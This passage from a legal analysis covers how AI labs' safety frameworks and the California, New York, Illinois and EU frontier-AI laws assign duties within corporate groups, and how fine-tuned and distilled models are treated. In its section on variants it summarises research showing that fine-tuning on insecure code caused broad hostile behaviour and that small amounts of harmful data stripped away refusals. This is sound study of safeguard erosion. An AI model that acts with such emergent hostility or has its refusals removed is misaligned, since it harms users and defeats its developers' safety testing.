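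Meta repeats the company-wide promise to the public. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which Meta posted the day after the date on the new version, says the standards "apply across our frontier deployments". The post also tells people who use Meta AI in Meta's apps that the company evaluated the underlying models across many kinds of risk before making them available. The FTC could treat that as an express claim to consumers. If a product team shipped an unevaluated model in one of those apps, Meta could not easily argue that the promise bound only its researchers.

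However, the definition covers only models that Meta itself is developing. If Meta built a feature on another company's model without substantially modifying it, the framework would not require Meta to test that model. Meta has a separate risk review for new launches across the company, but it has not promised to use the framework's thresholds in that review.

### Company, lab or unclear

| Framework | Who "we" are | Models covered | Where "outside" begins | What remains unclear |
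|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Google, though the lab publishes it | General-purpose Google models near or above the level of Google's others | At "entities outside of Google" | Which subsidiaries and other Alphabet companies are part of Google |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Microsoft | Its own models that frontier AI laws cover, plus heavily fine-tuned ones | Not defined; testing starts during training | Whether subsidiaries such as LinkedIn are included |
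| Meta, version 2 | Meta, including research and product teams | Models it develops that are capable enough or use at least 10^26 operations | Beyond "Meta personnel" | How it treats other developers' models in its products |

All three texts commit a company, not just a lab. Meta's is the most complete, because it still applies when a model is used in the company's products, whichever team is responsible. Microsoft's commits the company as a developer but makes few promises about its role as a seller of other companies' models. Google's is the hardest to classify, but it most likely covers every Google division and not the rest of Alphabet. Its earlier versions came closer to committing only a lab, because they referred to "Google DeepMind".

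If LabCo copied Google's definition of external deployment, ProductCo and BoughtCo would both be outside entities. LabCo would have to assess its model before giving ProductCo the weights or letting BoughtCo query the model. But LabCo would have promised nothing about what either company did afterwards.

If ParentCo adopted Meta's wording for the whole group, ProductCo's staff would count as insiders and could receive the model without the pre-release checks. The group would have to do those checks when ProductCo launched its product. Under Microsoft's wording, LabCo would already have begun testing during training, so the handover would matter less.

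A group could combine the advantages of these approaches with two definitions. It could define "we" as the parent and every company it controls, so that the promise covers every subsidiary. It could define "external deployment" as giving a model to anyone outside the company that built it, including a sister company, so that the checks still happen before the handover. None of the three companies has written its framework this way.

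## Who the law treats as the developer

Statutes apply no matter how narrowly a company words its own framework. Closely related laws in California, New York and Illinois put duties on whoever trained a frontier model, while the EU AI Act puts them on whoever markets it. In a corporate group, one company may train the model and another may market it, and the parent may do neither.

### California's definitions

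Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Three definitions in the text, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), settle most questions about who is covered:

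- A frontier developer is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", which means a model above 10^26 operations.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, was more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.
- An affiliate is "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", including through intermediaries.

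Under SB 53, affiliates matter only for the revenue test and have no duties of their own. LabCo is a large frontier developer only because of the group's revenue, including ParentCo's, but ParentCo has no duties because it trained no models. Revenue from any business in the group counts, even one unrelated to AI, such as a chain of shoe shops.

An ordinary frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model it deploys, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It must not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise its risk assessments. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the group's revenue determines whether LabCo faces them.

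SB 53 does not define "control". A majority of the votes would surely be enough, but a large minority stake with board seats is a harder case. An individual can also have control, so two companies with the same controlling shareholder would normally be affiliates even if neither owns shares in the other.

It can be difficult to say which company in a group "trained" a model, because one may employ the researchers, another may own the data centre, and a third may approve the budget. DeepMind Technologies Limited does research for Google with staff employed by other Alphabet companies, so either it or Google LLC, or perhaps both, could count as having trained a Gemini model. The words "initiated the training" might also cover a parent that orders a training run, though approving a subsidiary's annual budget seems too remote. SB 53 does not define "person" and requires courts to interpret the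 law liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help an official argue for the wider reading.

The problem mostly disappears when the lab is a division. Meta Superintelligence Labs is not a separate legal entity, so the frontier developer is Meta Platforms, Inc., and the duties apply to the whole company, including its product teams.

### A framework the state can enforce

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights and risks from internal use. If the developer breaks its own framework, only California's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

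Under the voluntary commitments, the FTC would have to show that a broken promise was likely to mislead consumers, whereas California's Attorney General now only has to show that the company did not do what its framework required.

However, the developer still decides what its framework says. SB 53 does not set a level of risk at which a company must stop or prescribe any particular test. As with a voluntary promise, ProductCo's untested launch puts LabCo in breach only if LabCo's framework covers releases by the rest of the group. A lab that promises more on behalf of its group therefore takes on more legal risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to narrow the framework.

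LabCo can also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material modification and the reasons for it. Read literally, the law would let it drop a rule, release the model the next day and publish the change three weeks later. The Attorney General might argue that a company must comply with the version it has published, and no court has ruled on the point.

If ParentCo orders LabCo to release a model in breach of the framework, LabCo commits the violation and pays the penalty. A $1 million penalty is 0.5% of LabCo's yearly revenue and 0.002% of the group's. Still, the duty gives LabCo's directors a legal ground for refusing the order, which they lacked under a voluntary policy. ParentCo could replace those directors or have them rewrite the framework, but the change would have to appear in a published document.

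Several smaller provisions also apply only to the developer itself. A large frontier developer must share employees' anonymous safety reports with its own officers and directors every quarter, but it need not send them to ParentCo's board, which can overrule LabCo. The ban on false claims about a framework covers what a developer says about its own compliance. A claim by ProductCo that a product was "tested under LabCo's safety framework" would fall outside the ban and be left to general consumer-protection law. The new whistleblower rules restrict only frontier developers. If a sister company employs the lab's safety staff, as DeepMind Technologies does, the rules might not cover that employer, although California's general whistleblower law would still apply.

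### When a sister company receives the model

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to a "third party" for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The law does not define "third party", so it is unclear whether ProductCo is a third party to LabCo.

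If it is, LabCo deploys the model when it hands over the weights, and its report is due by then. LabCo could try to rely on an exception for models shared mainly for "developing or evaluating" them. ProductCo's fine-tuning is arguably development, but its purpose is to sell a product, so the exception fits poorly.

If ProductCo is not a third party, the handover is internal. LabCo would then have to cover it in the parts of its framework on extensive internal use, and in the summaries of internal risks that it normally sends to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months. The public would not see those summaries. LabCo would have to publish its report when customers got access, if a court agreed that LabCo was making the model available through ProductCo. A court probably would agree, because otherwise any developer could avoid publishing reports by selling through an affiliate.

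Incident reporting also depends on cooperation between the companies. LabCo must report a critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models within 15 days of discovering it. ProductCo runs the service, so it would often find out first. SB 53 does not require ProductCo to tell LabCo, and general law determines whether ProductCo's knowledge counts as LabCo's.

### New York and Illinois

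New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally used a test based on computing to define large developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the computing test with one based on revenue, which narrowed the class of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

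New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines affiliate, frontier developer and large frontier developer as California's law does, so it creates the same asymmetry. Its framework duty is slightly stricter because the developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act gives private parties no right to sue. The developer can still argue that another person was responsible for a harm, so LabCo could blame ProductCo.

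New York defines "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert". If LabCo ran the training while ParentCo directed it and ProductCo supplied the data, the Attorney General could argue that the three together were the frontier developer. But the definition of an affiliate treats each controlled company as a separate person, and the revenue test adds those companies' revenues together, which would be unnecessary if every corporate group were already one person. The "acting in concert" phrase is therefore more likely to apply to companies that train a model together than to companies that merely share an owner.

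New York's other addition is a disclosure statement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current one on file with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. The statement has to give:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- its principal address and its offices in New York
- its owners, in more or less detail depending on whether the group is publicly traded
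- three contacts for questions from officials.

If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the statement lists everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer or did so in the previous five years. If the parent is publicly traded, the statement lists only those who own at least half of the developer. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information materially changes. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.

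For Google, the statement should show which legal entity operates as "Google DeepMind", because that entity will have to declare the name as one it uses. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. A statement from Google LLC would also name Alphabet as an owner. It would not have to mention Waymo, Isomorphic Labs or any other company that Alphabet owns alongside Google, even if one of them sells the developer's model.

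Illinois followed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the state's thresholds "materially identical" to those in California and New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same broad definition of a person and the same maximum penalties as New York's law. It differs slightly on deployment, because sharing a model with a third party mainly for research does not count as deployment. If LabCo gave BoughtCo access only to study its model, Illinois would not require LabCo to publish a report, even if BoughtCo were a third party.

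Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. The audit and framework requirements take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the disclosure statement becomes mandatory. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff real power to carry out its framework. A competent auditor of LabCo would presumably ask whether ParentCo can overrule those staff, but the law does not give the auditor a right to inspect ParentCo.

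### Providers in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is the person or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark", whether or not they charge for the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 101* reproduces the full definition next to the rules on fines. A parent company that trains nothing can therefore be the provider. If ParentCo has LabCo build a model and sells it as ParentCo Assistant, the provider's duties fall on ParentCo.

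The EU's AI Act applies regardless of a developer's revenue. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training used more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risks, and its provider must evaluate the model and reduce those risks. LabCo's model was trained with thirty times the 10^25 threshold.

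In July 2025 the Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). They aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. They deal with several arrangements in which more than one company takes part:

| Arrangement | Provider of the model |
|---|---|
| One company has another develop the model, then markets it | The company that commissioned and markets it |
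| A consortium develops the model | Usually its coordinator, sometimes the consortium itself |
| A developer supplies the model in the EU to a company that builds it into a product | The developer |
| A developer supplies the model outside the EU, and the recipient sells a product containing it in the EU | The developer, unless it clearly ruled out use of the model in the EU; then the recipient |

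Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final version of the guidelines expanded the examples about models built into other products, which fit LabCo and ProductCo well. If LabCo supplies its model to ProductCo in the EU, LabCo is the provider of the model and ProductCo is the provider of the AI system it builds. ProductCo could also become the provider of a modified model, but its fine-tuning used only a fifteenth of the original computation, well below the third that the guidelines treat as significant.

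The last row of the table is harder to apply when the companies share an owner. LabCo could license its model to ProductCo with a clause forbidding use in Europe, and ProductCo could sell there anyway. Under the guidelines' wording, ProductCo would then be the provider, although it might know little about how LabCo trained the model. Such a clause has some force between independent companies because the developer can sue for breach, but within a group ParentCo can prevent LabCo from suing. The Commission would have good reason to ignore the clause if the group plainly intended European sales from the start.

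The seller and the provider can easily be different companies. Google Ireland Limited supplies most of Google's services to people in the EU, but Google LLC is the more natural provider of Gemini because it owns the Google brand and leads the model's development. Signing the customer contracts does not by itself make a local sales company the provider.

A company becomes a provider only when it places a model on the market, so its duties during training are uncertain. The Commission had promised to explain how the duties apply at that stage, but Orrick found no significant explanation in the guidelines. A group that has not yet decided which company will market a model may not know which one will need to show the Commission the early risk assessments.

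### Whose turnover sets the fine

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of "their annual total worldwide turnover" or €15 million, whichever is higher. "Their" refers to the providers, and the article does not mention parents or groups. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, these powers began in August 2026 for newer models and will extend in August 2027 to models on the market before August 2025.

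For LabCo, 3% of its own turnover is $6 million, so the limit would be €15 million. Based on the group's turnover, the limit would be $1.5 billion. The gap could be just as wide in a real group. If DeepMind Technologies Limited were the provider of a model, 3% of its 2024 turnover of £1,325 million would be about £40 million, while 3% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue is about $12 billion. If Google LLC is the provider, it matters much less whether the limit is based on its own or the group's turnover, because most of Alphabet's revenue comes from Google's businesses.

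EU competition law addresses this problem through the concept of an "undertaking", an economic unit that can consist of several legal persons. When one of these persons breaks the competition rules, the Commission can hold others in the unit liable and calculate the maximum fine from the whole unit's turnover.

*Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009) is the leading case on parent company liability. The European Commission fined the Dutch chemicals group Akzo Nobel €20.99 million over a cartel in choline chloride, an animal-feed additive, and held the parent company jointly liable with its subsidiaries. The parent objected that it had taken no part, but the EU Court of Justice upheld its liability. If a parent owns all of a subsidiary, the court presumes that the parent exercises decisive influence over the subsidiary's market conduct. The parent can rebut the presumption by proving that the subsidiary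 acted independently, but that is very hard to do.

In *Sumal v Mercedes Benz Trucks España* (2021), the Spanish company Sumal sued a Daimler subsidiary for damages over two lorries it had bought from the subsidiary, after the Commission found that Daimler had taken part in a lorry cartel. The Court of Justice held that a subsidiary can be liable for its parent's infringement if the two form one economic unit and the subsidiary's business has a specific link to the subject of the infringement. Selling the same lorries that the cartel had covered could provide that link. The court also recognised that a conglomerate may contain several economic units, so a subsidiary in an unrelated business is not liable for everything its parent does.

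Applied to AI, *Akzo Nobel* would let the Commission treat ParentCo as responsible for LabCo and count the group's turnover. *Sumal* would support extending liability to ProductCo, which sells the model, but not to the shoe shops. At Alphabet, Google Cloud's sales of Gemini would be much easier to link to an infringement than Waymo's taxi rides.

Whether any of this applies to Article 101 is unsettled. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* describes the AI Act's fines in general as based on "total worldwide annual group turnover". That reading fits the requirement that fines be dissuasive. A group also has considerable freedom to decide what its lab earns, especially if the lab sells only to sister companies, so it could easily keep a limit on fines low if that limit were based on the lab's own accounts.

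Data-protection law gives some support to the group reading. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bases its largest fines on the turnover of an "undertaking", and in 2025 the Court of Justice confirmed in *ILVA* that the word has its competition-law meaning when calculating the maximum fine. But that regulation's fining rule uses the word "undertaking", and its preamble expressly refers to competition law, whereas Article 101 of the AI Act doesn't use the word.

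The omission of "undertaking" from Article 101 is unlikely to be an accident, because Article 99, which sets fines for other breaches of the AI Act, uses the word. The text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* provides for a fine based on a percentage of turnover "if the offender is an undertaking". A court could conclude that lawmakers meant something narrower in Article 101, or that Article 99 needed the word only because its offenders include people and public bodies without any turnover.

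The procedural rules also tend to support the narrow reading. Under the *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission addresses its preliminary findings to "the provider", which then has at least 21 days to respond. In competition cases, by contrast, the Commission has to send its objections to each company it intends to fine, including parent companies. The 2026 rules do address ownership elsewhere, requiring the Commission to consider shared ownership and management when judging whether an outside expert is independent of a provider.

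A court could accept one part of the doctrine and reject the other. Using the group's turnover to calculate LabCo's maximum fine requires only a broad reading of "turnover". Making ParentCo pay requires treating it as the provider, or as one unit with the provider, which is a bigger step because the text defines a provider as a "natural or legal person". The Commission is therefore more likely to succeed in raising the maximum fine than in making ParentCo pay it. Until a court decides, a group would be unwise to assume that its lab's fine cannot exceed €15 million.

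The Commission may have a more effective power than a fine. The implementing regulation allows it, in urgent cases, to order interim measures that keep a model off the EU market. Such an order would stop LabCo's model from earning money there, regardless of whose turnover counts toward a fine.

### What each company owes

The table assumes that ProductCo sells the model in all four places, and that LabCo supplied it in the EU without restrictions.

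| Law | LabCo | ParentCo | ProductCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, publish model reports, report incidents; up to $1 million per violation | No duties, though its revenue makes LabCo "large" | No duties if only its own training counts |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement; up to $3 million for repeat violations | Appears in LabCo's statement as owner; duties only if it "acted in concert" in the training | As in California, unless it "acted in concert" |
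| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in New York, with the framework and a yearly audit from 2028 | As in New York | As in New York |
| EU AI Act | Provider's duties for a model with systemic risk; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Provider only if it has the model developed and markets it as its own; its turnover may count towards LabCo's fine | Duties for the AI system it builds; provider of the model only if it commissioned it or LabCo excluded the EU |

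ProductCo's position in the three states depends on whether LabCo's original training counts towards ProductCo's total. It would count under Meta's computation test if the whole group had adopted that test.

### Whether duties should reach the controlling company

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed and Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have told courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliates jointly liable in some cases. This would have applied only if the group had structured itself to unreasonably limit or avoid liability, and that structure made it harder to collect penalties or damages or to obtain a court order. SB 53 has no such clause. Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 were mainly to its focus on the largest models, whatever their use.

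A draft of Illinois's SB 315 dealt with affiliation more indirectly. It would have excused the original developer when an "unaffiliated person" modified its model, and made that person a frontier developer if they met the definition on their own. This implied that the original developer might have remained responsible when an affiliate modified the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 21 May, deleted both provisions without giving a reason, and they do not appear in the final law. LabCo's responsibility for ProductCo's version therefore depends on the general definitions.

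People who favour putting duties on the controlling company can point to the revenue test. If a group's wealth is a good reason to expect more of its lab, the company that controls that wealth should have to make sure the lab can comply. Only ParentCo can order ProductCo to stop selling the model. A penalty that only LabCo pays also does little to influence ParentCo's decision.

The objection is that common ownership is weak evidence that a company had anything to do with a model. An investment fund that controls an AI lab may also control a hospital chain and a furniture maker, and all of them would be affiliates. Requiring each to publish a framework or file reports would cost money and give officials no useful information. It could also discourage investors from taking control of labs that need capital. The lab's staff know the model best, so placing duties elsewhere might produce paperwork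 from people who have never tested a model.

This objection is convincing against a rule for every affiliate, but less so against a rule for the parent alone. A parent can decide when the group releases a model without having trained it. A passive owner that leaves such decisions to the lab is a harder case. A law could exempt it by covering only parents that actually direct development or release, but officials would then have to prove what happened in private conversations between two companies. To avoid this, a law could adopt the presumption in *Akzo Nobel* and treat a sole owner as responsible unless the owner, which has the evidence, shows that the lab makes its own decisions. A different approach would impose the duties on whoever holds the model.

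Public opposition has so far focused on other companies. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that opponents in Illinois argued the definition of a frontier model could come to cover more firms than lawmakers intended, particularly smaller ones. The next formal opportunity to revisit the definitions is in California, where the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider how easily a company can tell in advance that it is covered and how easily outsiders can check. A duty on the ultimate parent would meet both criteria fairly well when the parent is a listed company, because its accounts and a list of its main subsidiaries are already public.

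## Fine-tuned, distilled and product versions of a frontier model

Product teams rarely ship exactly the model that a lab tested. They may train it further on code or a customer's documents, connect it to a search engine and other software, or replace it with a smaller model that learned from its answers and costs less to run. The lab's test results then describe a model that no customer uses. Repeating every test after every small change would be very expensive, so frameworks and laws need a rule for when a variant counts as a new model.

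### How a variant can become more dangerous

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour well beyond the task its developer had in mind. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a model answering programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions. A version fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally, so the content of the examples caused the change rather than fine-tuning itself.

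A product team could easily train a model on insecure code by accident if it used a large collection of customers' code without checking it for flaws. The experiment used only flawed examples, so a collection in which only some of the code is flawed would probably have a weaker effect.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a comparison version of GPT-4o on data in which 2% of the examples complied with a harmful request, and it accepted far more harmful requests than the version trained on insecure code. Google DeepMind says one reason to protect model weights is that anyone who can modify them may be able to remove the safeguards.

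Distillation can pass on much of a large model's ability at a small fraction of the cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this in *DeepSeek-R1*, also from 2025. It used its large R1 model to help produce about 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned smaller models from other developers on them. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained the same small model directly, rewarding it for correct answers over more than 10,000 steps, and that version scored only 47%.

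Mathematics is harmless, but skills in biology or hacking could plausibly transfer the same way. If BoughtCo leaves LabCo's refusals out of its training examples, its small model is unlikely to learn them.

Adding tools to a model changes what it can do without further training. A model that can only describe a cyberattack may be able to attempt one once a product team lets it run code.

### When developers test a variant again

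Google DeepMind treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come primarily from the same "foundational training run", the long first stage of training. ProductCo's fine-tune would almost certainly be a version of LabCo's model under this definition, since LabCo's run accounts for about 94% of the fine-tune's training operations.

Google's staff typically check a version after each round of later training to decide whether it has improved enough to need another full assessment. They consider its origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and may run shorter, automated forms of the dangerous-capability tests. They compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment, so several small improvements can together require a new full assessment.

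This check covers only ability. A fine-tune that made a model more willing to answer biology questions, but no better at biology, would not trigger a new capability assessment. This is reasonable for a model far below every threshold, because Google measures its abilities without relying on safeguards. Once a model reaches a misuse threshold, however, whether its release is acceptable depends in large part on its safeguards. Google requires a review of the remaining risk before such a model is deployed externally, and its glossary allows "model" to mean a single version. This most naturally means that each version needs its own review, but Google doesn't say so explicitly.

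Distilled models fit Google's definition less easily. A distilled model has often had its own first stage of training, but gets much of its ability from a larger model. If Google classed it as a new model, it might be too far behind Google's best to count as a frontier model, and Google would then have only the option of a lighter check.

Microsoft promises to assess its own models that frontier AI laws cover, and it also assesses a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The fine-tuned model gets the same initial assessment, a set of benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, whether the original was Microsoft's or another company's. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computation the other company used, it sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3×10^24.

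A smaller fine-tune is still subject to assessment if the framework already covers the original model. Microsoft repeats the initial assessment at least every six months, partly to catch capability gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Models with worrying benchmark results get a deeper assessment, which Microsoft promises to repeat if the deployed model's risk profile materially changes, such as through significant fine-tuning or by letting people fine-tune the model. These checks probably don't extend to a small fine-tune of another company's model, because the framework never required Microsoft to assess the original.

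Meta promises to publish what it calls a preparedness report, which describes a model's risks, test results and safeguards, for each closed or open release of a frontier model. It lists three main occasions for a new report:

- Meta has trained a new model from scratch.
- A significant update to a released model adds substantially to the total computing behind the last version with a report, or takes the model across a risk threshold.
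- Other significant changes materially increase the model's abilities in a relevant area. Meta's examples include new tools, software that lets the model work as an agent, and new kinds of input or output.

Meta's list is the clearest of the three on tools. If the WhatsApp team connected an unchanged model to software for biological analysis, Meta might have to publish a new report. Meta also promises to update an existing report after a major incident, or when it loosens its control over a model, for example by publishing previously private weights. But it qualifies the list with "as appropriate", which gives it some room to decide that a change does not need a report.

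All three companies also try to anticipate variants by testing a strengthened version of the original. Google gives the model extra software and computing power during its tests, Microsoft may fine-tune it for the dangerous skill, and Meta assesses it with the tools available in the planned deployment. If LabCo's testers had trained their model intensively on biology and it still fell well short of a threshold, ProductCo's ordinary fine-tune would be unlikely to reach that threshold. This inference is weaker if ProductCo has data or tools that the testers lacked.

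### How California and New York count later training

Under SB 53, the 10^26 operations that make a model a frontier model include the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" (definitions reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack). A lab that trained a model with 9×10^25 operations and then fine-tuned it with another 2×10^25 would cross the threshold, with a total of 1.1×10^26. The rule is harder to apply when two companies share the work.

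ProductCo's version took 3.2×10^26 operations to train, including LabCo's original run, so it is probably a frontier model. But ProductCo is a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and it used a fifth of that amount. A court would probably count only ProductCo's own computing, in which case ProductCo would owe no duties for the model even though it is a frontier model. Someone could argue that ProductCo must add LabCo's run, because the counting rule includes the original training, but that reading would make anyone who fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model a frontier developer.

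LabCo must also publish a transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of its model, a phrase that SB 53 doesn't define. Instead, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a report. LabCo could choose Google's ability test, Microsoft's one-third rule or something weaker. Google's framework uses the words "substantial modification" to introduce its test, so Google may have written that passage with this law in mind.

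California can therefore enforce a company's rule for variants if the company includes it in its framework. A court might still hold that "substantially modified" has a minimum meaning that no framework can narrow. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they have to apply the phrase without a stated criterion. Even when a report is due, a large developer only has to summarise the risk assessments its framework called for.

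### New York's deleted distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act originally covered some distilled models expressly. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. The Act's definition of distillation required the smaller model to have capabilities similar or equivalent to the larger one's.

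Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment removed that clause. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) does not mention distillation. It counts fine-tuning in the same words as California's law and also leaves large developers to describe when a modification is substantial. From January 2027, a distilled model will be a frontier model in New York only if it meets the general definition, including the threshold of 10^26 operations.

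The old clause might have covered BoughtCo's model. Suppose BoughtCo rented Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and got 4×10^14 useful operations a second from each. Its 4×10^24 operations would take about 2.8 million chip-hours and cost about $5.6 million, which is just over the limit, though cheaper chips would have brought the cost under it.

BoughtCo itself would probably have avoided the original Act's main duties anyway. Those duties applied to large developers, which Cooley explains had to have spent more than $100 million on computing in total, and BoughtCo had spent far less. LabCo's original run would have cost about $420 million at the same prices, so the clause would have worked well against a lab that distilled its own model. It would have been much less useful against a newly bought affiliate unless officials could combine the companies' spending.

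### Europe's one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat changes by the original provider differently from changes by anyone else. Anything the provider does to a model after the start of its main training run, or that someone else does on the provider's behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle. If the model poses systemic risks, the provider must keep assessing them throughout that lifecycle. Changes of any size count, and Orrick points out that the one-third rule never applies to the original provider.

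A "downstream modifier" is a party that changes the model and is "distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf". The modifier becomes the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indication of such a change is that it takes a third of the computation used to train the original model. The Commission argues that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect the risks.

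By the same reasoning, the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes and account for them in its own assessment. This is an inference from the Commission's explanation. The guidelines don't require LabCo to test each customer's variant.

The limit for LabCo's model is 10^26 operations. ProductCo's fine-tune used 2×10^25, about 7% of the computation used to train the original, so ProductCo does not become the model's provider. But a model trained from scratch with half the fine-tune's computation would reach the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

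The result changes if ProductCo cannot be expected to know LabCo's figure and cannot estimate it. The Commission then replaces the limit with a third of 10^25, the same fallback that Microsoft uses, and ProductCo's fine-tune used six times that much compute. An outside customer could face this problem if LabCo kept the number secret, but ProductCo would find it hard to claim ignorance because it can ask its sister company.

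If a modifier crosses the limit for a model with systemic risk, the new version is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks, but its technical documentation need only cover the modification.

Whether an affiliate is a separate modifier depends on more than its legal personality. ProductCo is a different company from LabCo, but if LabCo hired it to fine-tune the model for LabCo's own release, ProductCo would be acting on LabCo's behalf, and LabCo would remain responsible for the whole model. The Commission also considers control over the weights important, for example when fine-tuning takes place through an interface. If ProductCo only sent training data to LabCo's servers, the Commission might decide that LabCo had made the change.

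The case is harder when a parent directs both companies. ParentCo could tell LabCo to supply the weights, tell ProductCo how to fine-tune them, and then describe ProductCo as an independent modifier. For a 7% change, that description lets ProductCo avoid a provider's duties and leaves LabCo responsible only for what it could foresee. The guidelines have no special rule for affiliates, but they require a case-by-case assessment. The Commission could reasonably ask who planned the modification and whose product it served, and give little weight to the companies' separate registration.

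The Commission names distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If LabCo distilled its own model, the small version could therefore count as part of the large model's lifecycle and carry the same duties. That rule does not cover BoughtCo's model if BoughtCo acts on its own behalf. If BoughtCo trained the small model from scratch on LabCo's outputs, it has developed its own model, and the comparison with LabCo's computation does not matter.

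BoughtCo used 4×10^24 operations, forty times the 10^23 at which the Commission generally considers a language model general-purpose. BoughtCo would have to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy if it sold the model in Europe. But it used only 40% of the 10^25 operations that create a presumption of systemic risk.

The AI Act's preamble also counts computing used to generate synthetic training data, which should include the operations LabCo's model performed to answer BoughtCo's questions. Counting them would rarely change the result. If LabCo's model used a trillion parameters for each token, generating ten billion tokens would take about 2×10^22 operations, half a percent of BoughtCo's total. LabCo used 75 times BoughtCo's total to train its model, but the preamble does not mention counting the computing used to train the model that supplied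 the data.

### Who must test the two variants

In the first three rows, we assume that ParentCo has adopted the developer's rule for the whole group. In the other rows, we apply the law to the companies as they are.

| Rule | ProductCo's fine-tune: 2×10^25, about 7% of LabCo's run | BoughtCo's distilled model: 4×10^24, about 1.3% of LabCo's run |
|---|---|---|
| Google's | Full assessment only after a material gain in ability that undermines the earlier reasoning | The same if it counts as a version of LabCo's model; otherwise perhaps only an optional check |
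| Microsoft's | Initial assessment before deployment and at least every six months, because frontier AI laws probably cover the version; deeper assessment if the results call for it or the risk has materially changed | Nothing, unless a frontier AI law covers the model or BoughtCo built it by heavily fine-tuning an existing one |
| Meta's | New report if the fine-tune materially increases relevant abilities | Covered only if the model is capable enough |
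| California, and New York from 2027 | No duty on ProductCo; LabCo reports if it deploys the version and considers it substantially modified | No duty on anyone |
| EU | No model duties for ProductCo; LabCo should allow for foreseeable changes | BoughtCo documents the model; safety testing only if it qualifies by ability or the Commission designates it |

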